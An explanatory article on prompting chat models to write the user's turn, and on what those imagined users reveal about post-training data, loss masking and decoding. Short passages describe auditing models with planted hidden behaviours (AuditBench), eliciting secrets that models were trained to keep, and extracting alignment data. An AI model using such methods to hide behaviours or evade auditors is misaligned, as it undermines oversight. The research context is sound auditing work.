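# What the users a chat model imagines reveal about its post-training

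## Chat models, post-training and the user's side of a conversation

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a language model trained to answer messages in a conversation. Normally a person writes the user's messages and the model writes the replies. But because the model works by continuing text, it can also write the user's messages. Given only the opening of a conversation, it will produce a message under the user's label, with a topic, a tone and an apparent author, called the *imagined user*. Researchers can collect many such messages and, as with a survey sample, count what the imagined users ask for, who they seem to be and how many want help with something harmful. These counts may reflect *post-training*, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, and training data that companies rarely publish.

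### One long text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "Once upon a", most of the probability should go to "time". Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

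$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\prod_{j=1}^{n} p(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

A model acquires these probabilities during pre-training. Developers run it over a huge collection of books, articles, code and web pages, and adjust its weights (the numbers inside the network) to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The collection includes web forums, where many people ask for help. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pre-trained model to an author with a large cast of characters, because the model has to simulate the participants in a forum discussion, including their goals and writing styles, to predict how it continues. A model can therefore write as a person asking for help before developers train it to be an assistant.

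A base model, meaning one that has had only pre-training, is bad at answering questions. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook *The RLHF Book*, gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since lists of questions are common in its data. A model trained further on instructions replies that the capital is Paris.

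This further training uses a *chat template*, a fixed layout of special tokens that mark where each message starts and stops and whether it is a system, user or assistant message. The system message holds standing instructions, such as an order to talk like a pirate. The *user turn* is any text under the user label, whether a person or the model wrote it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Layouts differ between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were fine-tuned from the same base model but use different markers, and either one performs much worse with the wrong set.

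*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) divides a user's message and the text around it into a pre-query part, the query and a post-query part. The table divides a short conversation this way, using the paper's example question and the template of Meta's Llama 3 model, with the special tokens described in words.

| Part | What stands there | Who normally supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-query part | A marker that opens a role label, the word "user", a marker that closes the label | The chat software |
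| Query | "What material should I use to build a nest?" | The person |
| Post-query part | A marker that ends the message, then a role label with the word "assistant" | The chat software |
| Reply | Some advice about twigs and dry grass, then the marker that ends the message | The model |

A chat model writes a reply because the text in front of it ends with the assistant's label. Nothing in the network itself restricts it to writing replies. Hugging Face's documentation warns programmers that if they leave that label out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The same behavior can be used to generate user queries. If the text is cut off after the pre-query part, just before the user's message would begin, the most likely continuation is a query. Xu and colleagues used this approach to produce 4 million instructions from Llama 3.

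### Whose words training rewards

Post-training uses conversations in the template's format. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model has trained on, describes a common recipe of supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning. These phases get their training signal from different sources, but differ much less in whether they apply it to the user's words or the assistant's.

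Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but on prompts paired with responses that show the behaviour developers want. Usually only the assistant's tokens contribute to the loss, so SFT doesn't train the model to predict the user's prompts.

Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, and developers fit a second model to the rankings and use its scores to train the chat model further. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the second model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so training again raises or lowers the probability of the assistant's wording.

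The last phase, reinforcement learning, has the model write its own answers and rewards the ones that succeed. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on post-training, draws the line between this phase and preference tuning by the judge. Preference tuning relies on a learned judge, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on a program, such as a unit test for code or an exact-match check for a sum. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems for such training, states the quantity to maximise:

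$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the model's answer. The reward *r* is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference version of itself, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Every probability in the formula is the probability of an answer given a prompt. The formula doesn't include the probability of the model writing *x* itself, so the reward does not directly change how the model writes the user's side of a conversation, and the penalty does not directly keep that side close to what the reference version would write.

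In SFT the same restriction to the assistant's words needs a deliberate step, because next-token prediction would otherwise cover the whole text. That step is *loss masking*: training only on the assistant's tokens, so that the model reads the user's tokens but does not learn them as targets. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For each token it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an early study of instruction tuning on public data, multiplies each token's loss by one or zero:

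$$L=-\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j\mid t_{<j}),\qquad m_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t_j \text{ belongs to the assistant's answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a question has 10 tokens and its answer has 20, pre-training would add up the losses on all 30, while masked fine-tuning adds up only the 20 losses on the answer. The model still uses the question to predict the answer, but it isn't penalized for assigning the question a low probability.

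According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), masking the prompt avoids wasting training signal and can keep a model from memorising prompts when it should learn to respond to them. In longer conversations, developers may compute the loss on every assistant message or only the last one, and the RLHF Book notes that the user's messages are masked either way. It adds that other post-training algorithms also mask the prompt.

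Masking the user's words is conventional but optional. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposed including them in the loss and leaving out only the template's markers. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) give prompt tokens and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1. With the prompt weight listed first, conventional fine-tuning uses (0, 1), and (1, 1) restores the pre-training objective. Unless a developer publishes the recipe, outsiders can't be sure which setting was used to train a particular model. Xu and colleagues report that models can produce good user queries even where developers had masked the instructions.

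### Three meanings of "the model's picture of its users"

The phrase could refer to any of three things, and evidence about one of them is not automatically evidence about the others.

The *user prior* is the probability distribution over first user turns that a model produces when given only the opening of the chat template, the part before the user's message. For example, a model given only this opening writes a question about building a nest. In ordinary use, the model never samples from this distribution because a person always writes the first message.

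The *expected next message* depends on the conversation so far. In an example from The RLHF Book, a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the assistant answers six, and the user asks whether it is sure. A model that gives this follow-up a high probability has learned something about how people react to silly answers, but it may still give a low probability to a user opening with a question about helicopters.

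Marks and colleagues tested this kind of prediction with a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias towards the task Claude prefers held across 50 variants, while the base model typically stayed near 50%. No obvious belief about users would explain this bias. It is more likely that the assistant's own preferences influenced the text it predicted for the user, which is a reason to be careful about treating predicted user turns as descriptions of users.

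The remaining sense is *inference about the person now speaking*. For example, when someone mentions that their lecturer wants the essay by Friday, the model pitches its answer to a student. This inference is a distribution over facts about a person, not over possible messages, so having the model write messages does not show it directly. A perfectly consistent reasoner would use the user prior in this inference, and the prior would matter most when a message reveals little about the person. Whether chat models are consistent in that way is an empirical question. The user prior is the main subject from here on.

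### Why anyone would look

Researchers could learn what kinds of users appeared in a model's post-training by reading the training conversations, but they usually don't have access to them. Xu and colleagues point out that anyone can download the weights of Llama 3's chat versions, but the *alignment data* used to train them, the curated prompts and answers that shape a model's behaviour or skills, remain private. They put the amount of this data at more than 10 million examples for the 8-billion-parameter version.

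Llama is not unusual in this respect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. On the properties of training data (its size, its mix of languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can access or rebuild it), companies scored 15% on average, and eight of the 13 scored zero. These questions cover training data as a whole, so the scores are weak evidence about post-training in particular, but they suggest that the prompts are unlikely to be public. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release model weights, but of the five data properties they disclosed only size. Little had changed by September 2026, when Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe that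 the standard definition of open source AI requires. There are exceptions, including a Swiss public consortium that Mozilla says released its model's weights, data and training code.

Sampling the user's turn is most useful when a model's weights are open but its training data is closed, since anyone who runs the model can decide where the template stops.

Real conversations are about as hard to get. Wan and colleagues give companies an average score of 25% for disclosing usage data. Companies publish reports on what people use their chatbots for, but *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of story-writing with chatbots, says outsiders can't verify the totals. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Anka Reuel of Stanford says in MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools seven existing sets of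 conversations whose users agreed to share them. Anthropic has partly addressed the complaint by letting three outside groups use its Claude data to study their own questions, but the groups received only aggregate findings, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a vendor's blog post.

The best public substitute is probably WildChat, a collection that the Allen Institute for AI built by offering free access to GPT models in return for the right to publish the chats. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) rates it highly but warns that it does not represent ChatGPT's users. The chatbots were hosted on a site for machine-learning developers, and heavy users dominate the logs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which followed how people's chats change over time, found enormous spikes of activity late in the collection that did not look like conversation, so it used only the chats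 from before September 2024.

Training prompts and real traffic are different collections, so we can't assume that a model's user prior reveals both. The RLHF Book advises developers to choose prompts that resemble the tasks they expect people to bring, so a prompt collection reflects the users they expect. It also reports that large synthetic datasets now work best for most tasks. An imagined user may therefore be based as much on a character another model invented as on any real customer.

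## How a chat model is made to write the user's turn

A chat model will write a user's message if the chat template stops where that message would begin. Choosing the settings is harder, because they affect which imagined users appear.

### The basic procedure

Xu and colleagues' program gives an open-weight model only the pre-query part of the template and lets it write until it produces the token that marks the end of the message. The program then starts again from the same opening, with nothing carried over, and usually gets a different message. Messages from the larger Llama 3 model include a question about how to handle stress, a puzzle about three switches and three light bulbs, and a question about what "sdrawkcaB" means.

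The model writes some messages more than once. To find these repeats, Xu and colleagues use a second model to turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. They measure the distance from each message to its nearest neighbour and remove the repeats. This suits their aim of building a training set, but someone counting users should count before filtering, because a message the model writes in 5% of draws, such as "Hello", would appear only once in the filtered set.

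An older method, Self-Instruct, shows a model some example questions and asks for more. Xu and colleagues used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to produce 100,000 examples with each method, and found that the Self-Instruct questions mostly followed the patterns of the examples the model had been shown. That would be a serious flaw in a study of imagined users, because the researcher's examples would determine much of the result.

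A chat model asked to play a user often goes back to acting as the assistant. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), this happened in 20–60% of conversations, while models trained specifically to write as users kept to the role in 91–98%. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated users are also too cooperative. When a Qwen model was given the goal of assembling flat-pack furniture and asked to write the user's request, it produced a long, formal sentence about reviewing the manual and organizing the parts. The researchers then found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with the user's role. When they pushed the activity along it, the request became "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture", followed by a short request for guidance. Across 100 goals, the average score for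 sounding like a user rose from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. Starting from the user's label avoids asking an assistant to play a role, although the assistant's voice can still come back.

### Scale and cost

Xu and colleagues generated 3 million user messages with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 1 million with the 70-billion-parameter version, using a server with four A100 graphics processors. Writing the messages took 1.55 hours for the smaller model and 3.5 hours for the larger one. Answering them took another 50 and 150 hours, respectively.

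The researchers estimate that renting such a server costs $0.12 per 1,000 question-and-answer pairs for the smaller model and $1.10 for the larger. Someone interested only in the users could skip the answers. If cost is proportional to running time, the smaller model's 3 million messages would then cost about $11 and the larger model's 1 million about $25. Collecting enough messages is easy at those prices, so the bigger risk is using the wrong settings.

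### What each setting changes

*Temperature* controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. If the model gives token *t* the probability *p(t)*, then at temperature *T* the software draws it with probability

$$p_T(t)=\frac{p(t)^{1/T}}{\sum_s p(s)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a message has an 80% chance of starting with "Write" and a 20% chance of starting with "What". At temperature 1, these probabilities are unchanged. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "Write" rises to 94%, and at 1.25 it falls to 75%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

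A related setting, *top-p*, removes the least likely tokens. At 0.99, the software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 99% and draws only from that set. This can exclude rare opening words, which is a problem when studying rare kinds of users.

Xu and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1.2 and top-p values from 0.99 to 1. Higher values slightly lowered the quality of the messages but made them harder and much more varied. *Every Sample Matters* (2025), which used the same method to produce programming questions, also recommends fairly high values for diversity. Xu and colleagues mixed many settings in their final collections. Only 300,000 of the 3 million messages from the smaller model, and 300,000 of the 1 million from the larger one, used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, the settings that sample from the model's own distribution. The full collections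 are therefore not a plain sample of the user prior.

Even a bland system prompt changes the user messages a model writes. Xu and colleagues tested one that described a chat between "a curious user" and a helpful assistant. It made the messages easier and generally worse, so they recommend leaving it out. They also used system prompts to choose the topic. When the prompt described a mathematics assistant whose user would ask complex mathematical questions, the model wrote mathematical questions.

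The system prompt can also set the imagined user's language. A prompt in Chinese, describing an assistant that answers in Chinese, led the model to write a question in Chinese about the history of AI. Counts of these users would mostly reflect the system prompt.

*A few opening words* can also steer the topic. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models short openings such as "Actually," and "This article presents," and collected 256,000 continuations. Mathematics and programming were among the most common topics after conversational openings, while medicine and biology became more common after openings that sounded like an article. Swapping one phrase for another of the same style made little difference. Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, so the continuations, which include stories and Bible commentary, are not samples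 of user turns. But there is no obvious reason why opening words would matter less after a user label.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) confirms this for user turns. In tests on models that had a secret to keep, the results depended heavily on the opening words of the user's message and on the assistant's reply before it. The researchers tried many combinations and kept ones that worked well. That is reasonable when looking for a secret, but it would bias a survey of imagined users, because the prompts would be chosen for the answers they produced.

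### Continuing a conversation

The same method works later in a conversation. The researcher supplies a question and an answer, adds the user's label again, and lets the model write what comes next. This samples the expected next message instead of the user prior. Xu and colleagues built 300,000 two-turn conversations this way with each Llama 3 model. The models, especially the smaller one, sometimes stopped writing as the user. To reduce this, the researchers added a system prompt about a user who asks follow-up questions.

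*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) is the most detailed study of the mid-conversation version. It tested 11 open-weight models: eight sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss, and GLM-4.7. Each model answered questions from five benchmarks covering school mathematics, difficult science and following instructions, then wrote the next turn under the user's label. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether that turn was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacted to something specific in the conversation.

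The judge agreed with human annotators on 90.5% of examples. Its kappa was 0.726, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is good enough to detect large differences, but the choice of judge matters. Replacing an earlier, more lenient judge with this one lowered the rate for gpt-oss-120b on one set of real conversations from 43% to 16%.

Genuine follow-ups were rare with greedy decoding. Qwen3.5-27B produced none on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, but at temperature 1 they made up 22% of its user turns. The table gives the results for the whole Qwen3.5 family on the same problems.

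| Parameters (billions) | Correct answers | Genuine follow-ups, temperature 0 | Genuine follow-ups, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| 9 | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 27 | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| 35 | 95.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| 122 | 95.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| 397 | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% |

Neither size nor accuracy predicts the follow-up rate well. The smallest model, which gets most of the problems wrong, writes genuine follow-ups about four times as often as the 122-billion-parameter model. Each rate comes from one sample per problem, but with 1,319 problems a gap that large is not noise. Temperature doesn't raise the rate much for every model, and gpt-oss-120b reached only 0.1% on GSM8K at temperature 1.

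The low follow-up rates on benchmarks may be partly due to the questions, since someone who gets the right answer to a school problem often has nothing more to say. Shekkizhar and colleagues also removed the last user message from real conversations and had models write a new one, and follow-up rates were mostly much higher. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, reached 36.7% on conversations about health, compared with 2% or less on two of the benchmarks.

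Two controls tested whether the user turn depended on the assistant's answer. In the first, the researchers cut off roughly the last quarter of the answer. A user should notice the missing text, and one generated user turn asked the assistant to complete its answer. On GSM8K, the rate of genuine follow-ups rose from 1% to 55% for GLM-4.7 and from 0% to 24.2% for gpt-oss-120b, but stayed at zero for Qwen3.5-27B.

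In the second control, the researchers added a question such as "What do you think?" to the end of the answer. After a poem about a eucalyptus tree, GLM-4.7 now wrote a user who liked the poem but had asked for at least 350 words. On the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, the added question raised the rate for gpt-oss-120b from 1.3% to 25.7%. GLM-4.7's overall rate barely rose, although 99% of its user turns changed. Only 6.3% of Qwen3.5-27B's user turns changed. So the measure depends on the conversation in some models, but Qwen's user turns often seem not to depend on the answer just above them.

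Shekkizhar and colleagues also trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model to collaborate better over several turns. Supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 examples raised follow-up rates from 1–2% to 46–48% on two benchmarks, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning raised follow-up rates to about 10% and preserved accuracy. Both methods targeted only the assistant's words, so the user turns a model writes can change without direct training on them.

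### Why the most likely message is a poor guide

Qwen3.5-27B reacts to its own answers on GSM8K about a fifth of the time when sampled at temperature 1, which reflects the model's distribution. At temperature 0, it appears unable to react because decoding always picks the most likely token.

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) explains the difference with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The single most likely sequence of 20 flips is all heads, with a probability of 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or about one in 1,250. Almost every real run contains some tails, because far more sequences mix heads and tails. Someone who looked only at the most likely sequence would conclude that the coin never lands tails.

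If 70% of a chat model's imagined users ask about programming and 30% ask about their health, greedy decoding would return the same message every time, and that message may well be about programming. A thousand random samples would cover both topics in roughly those proportions.

The most likely text can be one that the model hardly ever writes. Researchers had already found that a translation model's most likely output was often an empty string when *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) measured how often such models produce one. When an empty string appeared at all among 1,000 random samples, it appeared only 1.2 times on average. This may be relevant to chat models, since the largest Qwen3.5 model often wrote a single token or nothing when writing the user's turn.

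Many draws also seem to help in practice. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search for hidden behaviours they had planted in 56 models. Using ordinary chat, the agent found the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs, and giving it a basic tool for sampling user turns did not improve that. The rate rose to 53.2% when another model wrote a diverse set of starting prompts and the agent received all the results together. Some of this gain probably came from the variety of the prompts rather than the number of draws. The gain was concentrated in models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it.

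### What goes wrong

Many generated user turns don't look like anything a user would write. Shekkizhar and colleagues had their judge sort the turns by type, and each model family had its own typical failure. The table pools the five benchmarks.

| What appeared under the user's label | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier prompt again | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| The assistant's answer, repeated or continued | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
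| Planning text | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| A fragment or nothing | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Malformed text | 0.8% | 1.0% | 10.8% |
| A new task | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| A plausible follow-up | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

Qwen3.5 models typically fail by *restating the earlier prompt*. After solving a problem about a man who arm-wrestles 20 people, the 27-billion-parameter model copied the problem verbatim. One possible reason is training on conversations with a single question and answer, where the text after a user label is always an opening question. The template can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen3.5 models share one and their follow-up rates still range from 0% to 13.1% under greedy decoding.

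The main failure of gpt-oss when writing the user's turn is *slipping back into the assistant's voice*. In one case, gpt-oss-120b answered a question about the fabric needed for a robe, then used the user's turn to check whether its own answer had stayed within the permitted number of steps.

*Planning text* is more common with GLM-4.7. After writing a résumé, it continued as the user with "Here's a thinking process that leads to the suggested resume".

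The boundary between these categories and a genuine follow-up is not always clear. One gpt-oss turn that the judge accepted begins with a marker for the model's internal reasoning and works out whether a molecule is chiral. It builds on the conversation, as the definition requires, but it doesn't read like a message from a person. The high gpt-oss rates on science questions, up to 47% for the smaller model, are therefore weak evidence about imagined users. The opposite mistake, rejecting realistic users, is probably a smaller problem. The judge counts a new task as a failure even though real people often change the subject, but new tasks made up less than 2% of turns in every family.

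First messages avoid some of these failures because there is no earlier prompt or answer to copy, but they can still go wrong. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) sampled from the bare template to look for matches with training data. In one example from Qwen2.5 7B, the text under the user's label begins "Okay, so I need to figure out the value of the expression" and then works through the problem. An auditor who counted this as a mathematics question would identify the topic correctly but wrongly attribute the text to a user.

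*Repetition* is easier to detect. Kwon and Zou looked for phrases of at least ten characters that occurred five or more times in a row and filled at least 5% of the text. They found such phrases in 6.8% of outputs, with rates from 1.9% for DeepSeek's models to 10.3% for Qwen's. More than 96% of these texts kept repeating until they reached the length limit, so Kwon and Zou cut them off where the repetition began. Rates may differ when the prompt includes a chat template.

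Discarding all the failures changes the sample. If only a fifth of a model's user turns remain, any estimate based on them describes only that fifth, and the researcher should report the discarded share alongside it.

### What access the method needs

The researcher has to control the exact text that enters the model, including the chat template's special tokens. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware can do this, and they don't need to look inside the network.

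Most closed services don't let customers control the chat template. A customer sends a finished message, and the company's software adds the template around it, including the assistant's label. Barbero and colleagues note that this control is "not normally available for closed models", so their method doesn't directly apply to those models.

Even if a company's service returned user turns, they would be hard to interpret. Kwon and Zou studied only open models because a company may add hidden system prompts or edit the output before the customer sees it. System prompts change what imagined users ask, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a pattern came from the model or from the company's instructions.

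Companies can have their own models write user turns, as in the coin-flip experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders studying closed models like that one mostly depend on what the developer publishes.

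## Which part of training the imagined user comes from

Masked fine-tuning never directly trains a chat model to write the user's words, yet the model can still write a plausible question about building a nest. An auditor who wants to learn about post-training from such questions has to know where the model learned to write them. If it learned from web forums, the questions are poor evidence about the conversations a company chose.

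### The two losses

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, write the masked loss for an instruction *I*, a user's message *x* and an answer *y* as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}=-\sum_{i}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid I,x,y_{<i})$$

Without masking, the loss covers the whole text *t*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}=-\sum_{i}\log p_\theta(t_i\mid t_{<i})$$

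The all-token loss has an extra term for each token of the instruction and the user's message, and these terms push the model towards the mix of messages in the data. If women wrote 30% of those messages, the all-token loss is lowest, other things being equal, when women also make up 30% of the users the model imagines. The answer-only loss is the same whether that share is 30%, 60% or 90%, provided the model answers real messages equally well.

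This argument assumes that a model's questions and answers can change independently. In a real network, the same weights produce both, so the formulas alone can't show which part of training the imagined user comes from.

### Where the words could come from

Pre-training text, which includes web forums, is the obvious candidate for the source of the imagined user. Huang and colleagues had three models write as patients before any fine-tuning on medical conversations. Women made up 64.2% of the patients from Meta's Llama-1, 67.7% from Pythia, an open research model, and 62.6% from Llama-3. The Llama-3 version had already been through Meta's post-training, so only the Llama-1 and Pythia figures come from models without a developer's chat training.

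A model can also learn from chat-like data before post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes a stage in which developers mix general text with specialised material, including instructions and question-answer pairs. Studies it reviews found that a small amount of instruction data, such as 1% of the training samples, greatly reduced the instruction tuning needed later. If developers use the ordinary pre-training loss at this stage, the model learns the questions as well as the answers, and masking the questions later doesn't undo that. Barbero and colleagues found that the open model OLMo 2 was much more likely to reproduce a post-training example if similar examples had also appeared in its earlier training data.

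Some developers don't mask the user's words completely. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning: Does Prompt Loss Matter?*, found that giving the prompt a weight between 0.01 and 0.5 improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests when the training data had short answers. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a small Turkish chat model, describes a weight of 0.2, at which a ten-token question would count as much as two tokens of the answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the conventional choice. Its developers train the version that answers directly on every assistant turn and mask everything else.

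The remaining candidate is an *indirect effect through shared weights*. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) explains that masked text still affects how training changes the weights, because the model reads it while predicting the answer. If "my stomach burns after meals" helps the model predict "antacid", training strengthens that connection, and the model uses the same weights when it later writes a user's message.

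Such effects can be large. The assistant-only fine-tuning by Shekkizhar and colleagues used conversations about mathematics, but it raised the rate of genuine follow-ups in conversations about health from 36.7% to 54.4%. The experiment measured replies in the middle of a conversation, and nobody has shown that first messages change as much. Reinforcement learning can have a similar side effect. Barbero and colleagues found that it made the model more likely to write many of its training prompts, even though it didn't reward the model for writing them.

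Xu and colleagues suggest that masking doesn't stop their method because models retain "an implicit memorization of instruction distributions", a hypothesis they leave to future research. This would explain the nest question, but so would forum posts or chat-like data from an earlier stage of training.

### A test with a known share of women

The closest controlled test comes from Huang and colleagues, who used ChatDoctor, a collection of patients' questions and doctors' replies. GPT-4o labelled each patient as female or male from clues such as a mention of pregnancy, and the researchers agreed with all 100 labels they checked by hand. They then built nine training sets of 6,500 conversations, three sets each with 30%, 50% and 70% female patients. They fine-tuned each of the three models on every set twice, once on all tokens and once on answers only.

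To estimate the share from a finished model, the researchers gave it three openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and collected 2,000 continuations of each. GPT-4o labelled the imagined patients, then they dropped the unclear cases and averaged the three results. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true share, in percentage points.

| Model | Share of women before medical fine-tuning | Loss on | Error at 30% | Error at 50% | Error at 70% |
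|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 64.2% | All tokens | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama-1 | 64.2% | Answers only | 36.5 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| Pythia | 67.7% | All tokens | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Pythia | 67.7% | Answers only | 46.8 | 23.5 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3 | 62.6% | All tokens | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3 | 62.6% | Answers only | 23.6 | 5.8 | 14.0 |

Counting imagined patients works well when training covers the patient's words. For Llama-1, the average error is about 2.5 points when the loss includes all tokens and between 17 and 18 points when it includes only the answers.

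The errors under masking grow as the true share moves away from what the model wrote before fine-tuning. If Llama-1 had kept writing 64.2% women, its errors would have been 34.2, 14.2 and 5.8 points, close to the actual errors. At a true share of 30%, an error of 36.5 points can only be an overestimate, so these models wrote about two-thirds women. The three models trained at that share differed by a fraction of a point, so an auditor would have confidently reported a mostly female dataset when only 30% of it was women.

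The earlier distribution doesn't fully explain the results. When 30% of the patients in the data were women, about 77% of those the masked Pythia models wrote were women, which is further from the true share than Pythia was before fine-tuning. The pattern is less clear for Llama-3, because its error is smallest at 50% even though 70% is closer to its starting share. Its errors are consistent with writing roughly 55% women regardless of the data. In all three cases, the share of women among the imagined patients barely follows the share in the training set.

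Some information about the patients survives masking, but recovering it takes more work. Huang and colleagues trained at least 35 extra copies of each model on data with known shares of women, measured how often certain words appeared in the outputs, and fitted a predictor of the share of women to those frequencies. This roughly halved the average error on the masked Llama-1 models, to 8.5 points, and the error on Llama-3 was similar. On Pythia, the method did no better than always guessing 50%, which would give an average error of 13.3 points.

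The method needs data like the original and knowledge of the starting model. When the researchers built their reference copies from Llama-3 but tested Llama-1, the error under masking rose from about 7 points to about 20 at both the lowest and the highest share. Using the wrong starting model made little difference when the loss included all tokens. Huang and colleagues think the questions a masked model generates may still depend heavily on pre-training, and this result is good evidence for that.

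The experiment tests the user turn only indirectly. The researchers gave the models an instruction to fill in the sentence, then placed the patient's opening after the response marker, where the doctor normally writes. Training only on answers teaches a model to write as a doctor in that position. The errors might be smaller or larger if the opening followed a real user label. The models also trained on one narrow dataset five times, while a commercial chat model learns from a far wider mix of conversations.

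### When the answer gives the user away

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with medical conditions, using 50,000 conversations. Mental disorders were the main concern in 5.1% of them, digestive disorders in 12.7%, and childbirth (including pregnancy and infertility) in 10.6%. The errors are again in percentage points.

| Model | Condition | Before medical fine-tuning | Answers only | All tokens |
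|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | Mental | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama-1 | Digestive | 4.2 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama-1 | Childbirth | 9.9 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Pythia | Mental | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Digestive | 9.6 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Pythia | Childbirth | 9.9 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3 | Mental | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3 | Digestive | 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3 | Childbirth | 10.3 | 7.7 | 4.6 |

Masking does much less damage here than it did with gender. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because a patient's condition appears in both the patient's message and the doctor's reply, whereas gender appears mostly in the message. A model trained only on replies still learns that many of them concern the stomach, and this could carry over to the patients it writes.

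The errors are small partly because the shares are small. An error of 2.6 points on a share of 5.1% is about half the share. Comparing each masked model with the same model before fine-tuning is more informative. Pythia's error on digestive disorders fell from 9.6 points to 3.7 even though the loss excluded the patients' words, while its error on mental disorders didn't change. The experiment also used only one set of shares, so it doesn't show whether the estimates would have followed a change in the data, as they did for gender when the loss included all tokens.

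Models still have trouble generating childbirth cases even when the training loss covers all of the text. Before medical fine-tuning, Llama-3 wrote about childbirth in only 0.3% of cases. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training suppressed the topic, but the pre-training text or the wording of the openings seems a more likely cause, because Llama-1 and Pythia, which hadn't learned to follow instructions, started with almost the same shortfall.

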